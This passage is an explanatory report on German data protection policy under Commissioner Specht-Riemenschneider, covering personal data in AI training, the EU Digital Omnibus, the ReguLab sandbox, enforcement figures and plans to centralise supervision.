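- In the model. "Machine unlearning" tries to make a finished model forget something. Only 4 percent of the answers described it as usable. One respondent compared the task to removing Mickey Mouse: a developer can take out every official picture, but the model still knows the character from all the copies and references.
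- In the system around the model. A filter checks the output and blocks statements about the brother, or further training teaches the model not to make them.

The 76 percent wanted the last of these, which the slides describe as the only practical option at present, but also as treating the symptoms. A filter protects the brother from other users of the same chatbot, but it doesn't help if the developer publishes the model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter. Developers can reduce the problem beforehand by removing duplicates and names from the training data, or by using differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can influence the result.

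The office drew on the consultation for its AI guidance for federal bodies, published in December 2025. The guidance deals with the use of systems based on language models, such as chatbots, and covers legal bases, responsibility, sensitive data and people's rights. The GDPR does not let public authorities invoke legitimate interests for their official tasks, so these bodies generally need a statute that allows the processing. In her annual report, Specht-Riemenschneider asked them to consider data protection from the beginning, which is sensible because data is hard to remove later.

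### Her theses of October 2025

In *Eine deutsche Datengesetzgebung der Zukunft*, slides for a conference on AI in industry, Specht-Riemenschneider (2025) extended her criticism to the EU's digital laws as a whole. She argued that data protection law does not secure people's control over their own data, and that data economy law (the rules on data access and sharing) does not make data more usable for competition and innovation. She attributed both problems to market failures that the law does too little to correct.

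The problems she identified in markets based on consent also arise with training data. Asking millions of people for consent would cost a developer more than their individual contributions are worth, and the woman's decision would still affect her brother. The slides also list positive externalities, which are benefits to people outside a transaction. A hospital that prepares its scans for research pays for the work, but most of the benefit goes to future patients elsewhere, so it shares less than would be good for society.

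Her remedy was for the legislature to take more of the decisions itself. She wanted

- statutory legal bases for AI training that apply across all sectors, together with a right to object,
- privileged treatment in the law for certain purposes,
- clear bans on uses of data that society does not want, and
- stricter conditions for consent where the law continues to rely on it.

This resembles the opt-out scheme for patients' data that she and Blankertz proposed in 2021. But an opt-out is easier to organise for a hospital, which can write to its patients, than for a developer that scrapes the web and does not know whom to inform. An objection that arrives after training also raises the problem of deletion, so a right to object to AI training would have to take effect before training begins, for example through a central register that developers must consult. She does not go into such details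 in her slides, or say which purposes she would privilege or ban.

Germany could not have enacted all of this alone, despite the title of her talk. A general legal basis for commercial AI training has to come from the EU. The GDPR does leave member states some room, particularly for research and public tasks, and she pointed to several provisions that a German law could use.

### Her verdict on the Digital Omnibus

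The European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in the data part of its Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to show that the processing is necessary, weigh the interests involved and provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. That right would go beyond the existing one in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company override their objection if it has compelling grounds.

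In her annual report, Specht-Riemenschneider welcomed clarification of the purposes for which, and the conditions under which, developers may train AI on personal data. But she wanted training for the common good to be treated differently from purely commercial training. The Commission's article treats AI as a single category, so a hospital consortium looking for signs of cancer would rely on the same provision as an advertising company.

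Her distinction works well for models with one purpose but is harder to apply to a general language model, which a company trains for profit and doctors may later use for diagnosis. The developer does not know during training how much the model will serve the common good. A legislature could instead make the privilege depend on conditions, such as free access for researchers, but she did not specify any.

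She was more critical of the proposed change to the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to clarify that information is not personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. Such a change can matter more for AI training than an article about AI, because it can determine whether the GDPR applies at all. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and gave the records to an AI company that could not undo the coding, the company might be able to train on them without needing a legal basis under the GDPR.

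Specht-Riemenschneider objected above all to the procedure. She considered an omnibus, which shortens deliberations, unsuitable for complex changes such as this one, and she did not accept that the change was a mere clarification. She called for an impact assessment, evidence and careful consultation first. She shared the aim of reducing bureaucracy and took part in drawing up the DSK's own, less far-reaching amendments to the GDPR. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also opposed the new definition.

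### What the member states made of it

The Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, reversed its position on the AI article. In April 2026 it still rejected the provision in its draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, three weeks after Specht-Riemenschneider left office, the Council adopted a position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presented the agreement as a simplification of data protection, privacy and reporting rules.

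Under the main AI provisions, as *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains them, developers could rely on legitimate interests but would still have to weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. Sensitive data could remain in training material only incidentally, and a developer that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. In the case of the brother's depression, the law would then allow roughly what most respondents to the consultation had described as feasible.

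The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged, as the data protection authorities had asked, but it added an Article 25a. Under this article, coded data are not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. They become personal data again if the recipient passes them on to someone who can. The AI company in the hospital example might therefore still fall outside the GDPR, and Article 25a may undo much of what the authorities wanted to achieve by keeping the definition.

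The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the AI article a "digital expropriation". In *AI*, noyb argued that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful if a company connects it with AI, including the use of decades-old chats and posts and of data about people who were never its customers. It also considered the safeguards empty because the Council merely refers to duties and rights that already apply, such as the limited right to object in Article 21. Rudl (2026) recalled in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that consumer organisations and trade unions had also criticised the Commission's plans.

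If Cornelißen is right that the weighing of interests remains, Noyb overstates the effect, because a developer could still lose at that step. Many developers also rely on legitimate interests already. Noyb's criticism of the safeguards is harder to answer. Specht-Riemenschneider wanted a statutory permission with a right to object. But a right that people can use only for special reasons, after training they never heard about, gives them little in return for the permission. The Council's article also does not distinguish, as she does, between purposes that serve the common good and commercial ones. Some business lawyers had other objections. Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that the Commission's original proposals created more problems than they solved.

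Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl, but Noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both accounts may be right, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern other matters, such as cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. The government had come to share Specht-Riemenschneider's complaint about the missing assessment.

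The AI part of the Omnibus, which sets later deadlines for high-risk systems, has been in force since July 2026, but the data part is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs tabled on the GDPR and the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications. Until the three institutions agree, developers have to justify their training under the existing GDPR.

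## How did she want data protection supervision to work, and should it be centralised?

Specht-Riemenschneider wanted data protection authorities to tell developers, while a product was still in development, how they interpret the GDPR. She also said her own office was ready to supervise private companies throughout Germany, a plan the state authorities oppose.

### Advice first, sanctions for those who ignore it

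At the digital health fair DMEA in April 2026, Specht-Riemenschneider blamed legal uncertainty, rather than data protection, for stifling innovation, according to DMEA's *Compliant with data protection regulations from the outset*. Heise online's *BfDI* reports that at a 2025 congress in Berlin, she called data protection an advantage for Germany as a business location. She hoped for a digital economy based neither on total surveillance nor on commerce alone, unlike those of the US and China.

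She hoped for a business advantage more than she demonstrated one. Her point about uncertainty is stronger, although much of that uncertainty arises because the GDPR requires interests to be weighed against each other. An authority can tell a company early how it would decide. If the answer is no, the company saves money but still cannot build the product.

Her office already worked this way with telecoms providers. The GDPR requires providers to inform customers both fully and comprehensibly, and few companies know how to balance the two. Her staff would check a provider's draft and give a binding answer, which the provider could cite if customers complained. The office then published what it had learned as guidance for the whole industry. In return, Specht-Riemenschneider announced in the BfDI annual report for 2025 that she would make full use of sanctions against companies that disregarded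 this guidance. Inspections were still necessary, since her staff found that some smaller providers had stored itemised call records for ten years along with the invoices.

A dispute over the federal government's Facebook page shows how she combined advice with enforcement. Her predecessor, Ulrich Kelber, had banned the page in 2023. In July 2025 an administrative court in Cologne overturned the ban, finding that the government's press office did not share responsibility with Meta for the data processing. Specht-Riemenschneider appealed because she wanted a higher court to settle the question. She also published guidance for federal bodies and assured them that, until the matter was decided, she would not take measures against them for using social media.

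### ReguLab

ReguLab is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority works with the developers of a new technology to settle legal questions early. Specht-Riemenschneider set it up in 2025 and opened it in early 2026. According to heise online's *Legal uncertainty costs ideas*, she modelled it on the British data protection authority's sandbox, which had been running for five years.

Public bodies, research institutions and companies may take part. They need a concrete use for their technology and a fundamental data protection question, preferably one that many others face too. A project goes through four phases:

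1. Selection: the office invites applications on a particular topic, chooses projects and prepares a contract with them.
2. Onboarding: the office and the participants agree on a plan with goals and a timetable.
3. Legal assessment: over several months, the office's experts follow the technical work in regular meetings and assess it as it develops.
4. Documentation: the participants receive a confidential final report, and the office publishes a "ReguLab report" with the findings that others can use.

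The first call for applications concerned health insurers. German law allows them to search their data for signs that an individual member is at risk of illness. It is less clear whether they may train an AI system on these data, and when they need additional safeguards. By May 2026 the office had recruited participants from the health field, but their work had just begun and there were no results to judge the programme by.

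ReguLab cannot exempt anyone from the GDPR, so participants get an interpretation of the existing rules. When the government proposed general rules for such experiments, BfDI (2026) told the Bundestag that the proposed rules would probably have no specific effect on data protection, because the GDPR ranks above German law. ReguLab is separate from the AI Act's sandbox, which the Federal Network Agency runs.

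### The figures for 2025

Her office tested the effect of advice most directly on federal websites. Its staff adapted a tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor to look for embedded YouTube videos, which can send data from a visitor's device to YouTube before the visitor has agreed. They examined nearly 200 websites with more than 500,000 subpages and found signs of such videos on 38. The office wrote to the bodies responsible to explain the problem and suggest lawful solutions. After 20 weeks, about 60 percent had changed their websites, and the software found no more signs of the videos there.

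That is a good result for 38 largely automated letters, and staff could not have checked so many sites by hand. But roughly 15 federal bodies had not fixed the problem after almost five months, even though none had a business interest in the data. The office did not compare the letters with formal orders or with doing nothing, so the figures do not show how much the advice contributed. They are even weaker evidence about companies that earn money from personal data.

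Other figures show how the work of the office changed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal complaints under the GDPR | 2,513 | 3,313 | 5,329 |
| General enquiries | 5,162 | 5,225 | 6,330 |
| Advisory and information visits | 154 | 150 | 183 |
| On-site inspections | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Written inspections | 21 | 28 | 40 |

She increased advisory visits without cutting inspections much. The rise in complaints is weak evidence of whether her approach worked, because people may complain more when companies behave worse or when they know their rights better. The extra complaints put pressure on the office's 386 employees, so she created a central complaints unit.

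The largest sanction was a fine of 45 million euros against Vodafone. The BfDI did not name the company in its annual report, but heise online's *BfDI* named it in its coverage of the report's presentation in May 2026. Fifteen million euros was for failing to check partner agencies, where dishonest employees had invented contracts or changed existing ones at customers' expense. The other 30 million was for weaknesses in the login process for the online portal and hotline, which could have let strangers take over a customer's mobile number. Many online services send security codes to that number, so the strangers could also have got into other accounts.

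The fine shows that she was willing to punish a large company. It doesn't show that advice had failed first, or that the threat of sanctions makes advice work. The investigation had taken years and must have begun under Kelber. Specht-Riemenschneider reduced the fine because Vodafone cooperated, disclosed facts that incriminated it and paid immediately.

Advice also requires someone willing to listen. In the interview that opens the report, she said that data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, unlawfully process data billions of times and that her office could not reach them. Her own mobile number was among the data on sale in 2025. She said that after a year in office she wondered more often how effective the law was.

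### Asking the population

Specht-Riemenschneider also commissioned representative surveys, the "Datenbarometer", so that regulators would not rely on anecdotes about what people want. In one survey, two thirds of respondents could well imagine using a service that manages consent on their behalf, a type of service she had long promoted as a scholar. Another found that only about one person in ten actively used the electronic patient record. Among insured people who had not yet set up access, 42 percent saw no need for it at present. She took this as evidence that strict security was not what kept them away.

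The surveys are evidence against the claim that nobody cares about data protection. They are weaker evidence of what people will do, since it takes no effort to imagine using a free and convenient service. The figure on patient records also does not explain why the other 58 percent had not set up access.

### Several authorities for one project

A binding answer from the Federal Commissioner binds only her own office. If a Munich company took part in ReguLab, the Bavarian authority could still reach a different conclusion.

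Companies and researchers face the same difficulty when they work across states. A single company with branches in several states usually answers to the authority at its main establishment, but the subsidiaries of a group are separate companies and can answer to different authorities. For example, a group might run care homes through subsidiaries in Bavaria, Hesse and Saxony that all plan shifts with the same AI software, which uses data on sick leave. One authority might accept the software while another demands changes and the third is still examining it. A study by university hospitals in five states can likewise face five authorities.

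Sometimes federal and state authorities share responsibility for a single complaint. In 2025 the Federal Commissioner's office fined a telecoms provider 177,500 euros for failing to properly answer people's requests about their data. The provider had written to people about contracts that many could not remember signing. The Federal Commissioner was responsible from the point when a contract had supposedly been made, and a state authority was responsible for everything before that. The provider objected to the fine, and the case went to court.

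### Her offer to take over

In their coalition agreement of 9 April 2025, the CDU, CSU and SPD promised to centralise data protection supervision under the Federal Commissioner. DLA Piper's *Germany new government plans to centralize data protection supervision and reduce regulation* (2025) explained that this meant supervision of the private sector. Two days after the agreement, her office announced that it was available for these plans, according to CMS's *New developments in data protection*.

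The offer covered two tasks, both named in the headline of heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*: supervising the companies that the states now supervise, and promoting the use of data. The coalition wanted to add data use to the commissioner's title, and promoting it suited her earlier work on access to data.

The plan would have given her many more companies to supervise but few new powers over them, since the GDPR already gives every authority the same powers. The additional powers she wanted concerned public bodies. She asked to have her office's veto over the electronic patient record restored. She also wanted the legislature to repeal a rule that prevents the commissioner from enforcing an order against a public body while a court case is pending. This rule allowed the federal disaster relief agency THW to keep recording its employees'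 vaccination status during the pandemic despite her office's ban. A court confirmed that the practice was unlawful in July 2025, long after it had stopped mattering.

The government preferred a central solution for the EU's Data Act as well. The Act gives people and companies access to data from their connected products, such as cars or machines. If the data are personal, the GDPR applies too. The government's bill to implement the Act made the Federal Commissioner responsible for data protection in such cases, even for companies that the states otherwise supervise. The state authorities had objected to such plans in March 2025, as Medienservice Sachsen reported. Partial centralisation also has a practical drawback, because a car maker would answer to the federal office for data from its cars and to its state's authority for data about its staff.

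### The states' case and the Bundesrat's bill

The state data protection authorities (Datenschutzbehörden der Länder) warned in *Koalitionspläne zum Datenschutz bringen Nachteile für die regionale Wirtschaft* (2025) that a central authority would harm regional businesses and local people. They said they knew local conditions and that companies and clubs could reach them directly. Datenschutz Hessen added in *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) that centralisation would push aside the states' existing expertise.

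The argument for keeping supervision nearby is strongest for small companies. A bakery with three shops in one town already deals with only one authority, so it has no coordination problem and centralisation would mainly take away a nearby adviser. This is awkward for Specht-Riemenschneider, because early advice takes time and personal contact. An office with 386 employees would have to grow considerably to advise small companies across Germany. CMS noted that some companies value their contacts at "their own" authority and doubted whether a central authority could replace those contacts.

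Opponents also object that the constitution normally leaves the states to carry out federal law. This objection is serious, but Article 87(3) of the Basic Law allows the federation to create central authorities for matters on which it may legislate. It can add regional authorities beneath them only if the need is urgent and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, agrees. Centralising supervision is therefore easier than keeping centralised supervision close to companies.

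On 10 July 2026 the Bundesrat adopted its own bill, Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026), which leaves supervision with the states but obliges the authorities to cooperate:

- The DSK becomes a statutory body in which the federation and each state have one vote. Its decisions bind the member authorities, though companies and citizens cannot sue on the basis of them.
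- Affiliated companies, or research institutions working on a project, can apply for a single authority. For companies, it is the authority where the one with the highest German turnover is based. Institutions without turnover go to the authority of the one with the most employees working on the data. If nobody decides within a month, the law treats the matter as settled.
- Once an authority has assessed a system, its assessment binds the others wherever organisations use the system without substantial changes. The Bundesrat calls this "one for all".

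This would solve the care homes' problem. The group would apply for one authority, and that authority's view of the shift-planning software would apply in all three states. Other care companies using the same software would benefit too. The risk is that an authority with little technical experience examines a system first and the others have to accept its mistake. The bill leaves common standards for such examinations to the DSK's rules of procedure. Unrelated companies that develop a product together would not benefit, since only affiliated companies and research projects can ask for a single authority.

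### The intelligence services

Specht-Riemenschneider argued most strongly for a single overview when the government planned to take data protection supervision of the federal intelligence services away from her office. The plan would concentrate it in the Independent Control Council, which already oversees the foreign intelligence service, the BND.

She objected that people usually do not know when an intelligence service holds data about them and so cannot defend themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court requires independent supervision to make up for this. She argued that only her office could see all the systems that both the federal police and the intelligence services use. For example, if the BND passes a mistaken suspicion to the Federal Police, a single authority can follow it from start to finish, whereas two authorities might each see only half of the case.

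Her office's inspections in 2025 support her case for experienced supervision. They uncovered violations in six areas at the BND. In one file, the BND had deleted nothing since mid-2023 because it had no working deletion routine. In two other cases, the office could not check whether the BND had complied with the law because the BND and the Chancellery withheld documents. At the presentation of the report, she rejected the idea that supervision hampers the service, pointing out that the BND had 6,500 employees and her office supervised it with three people.

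These findings do not prove that only her office can do the work. The government could also argue that its plan gives one body a full overview, because the council would see everything about an intelligence service, including how it obtains its data. To avoid duplicate inspections, she proposed lifting the legal limits on what the council and her office may tell each other. This relies on cooperation and is closer to what the states want for private companies than to the centralisation she had offered to carry out there. She called the planned transfer the greatest defeat for data protection law so far.

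### The reform under her successor

The Bundestag elected Moritz Hennemann on 25 June 2026. He has a reputation for business-oriented data protection, Dachwitz (2026) wrote in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*. When Hennemann presented his priorities on 6 October, he promised supervision that would be neither especially hard nor especially lax. He praised plans to reform data protection but criticised the government for wanting to expand the intelligence services and weaken freedom of information, according to Dachwitz's *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“* (2026). Specht-Riemenschneider had also criticised the intelligence plans.

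On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted a two-page outline of the reform. The Federal Commissioner would supervise business "as completely as possible", while the states would continue to supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial private organisations such as clubs (Cornelißen, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*, 2026). The government expects the reform to make the law more uniform and reduce work for companies (Bundesregierung, *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett*, 2026).

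The outline would help the care homes as much as the Bundesrat's bill would, but the bill is better for medical research, one of Specht-Riemenschneider's main concerns. The outline would do less for the hospital study because most university hospitals are public bodies of the states and would remain under the supervision of the state authorities. If a company joined the study, the Federal Commissioner would be involved as well.

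The government relies on its power to legislate on economic and labour law and maintains that it does not need the Bundesrat's consent. Dachwitz (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*, described the result as a mega-authority. The state authorities rejected the outline in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026) and backed the Bundesrat's bill. The government still has to turn its two-page outline into a bill. Until parliament passes one of the two models, the states will continue to supervise most private companies.
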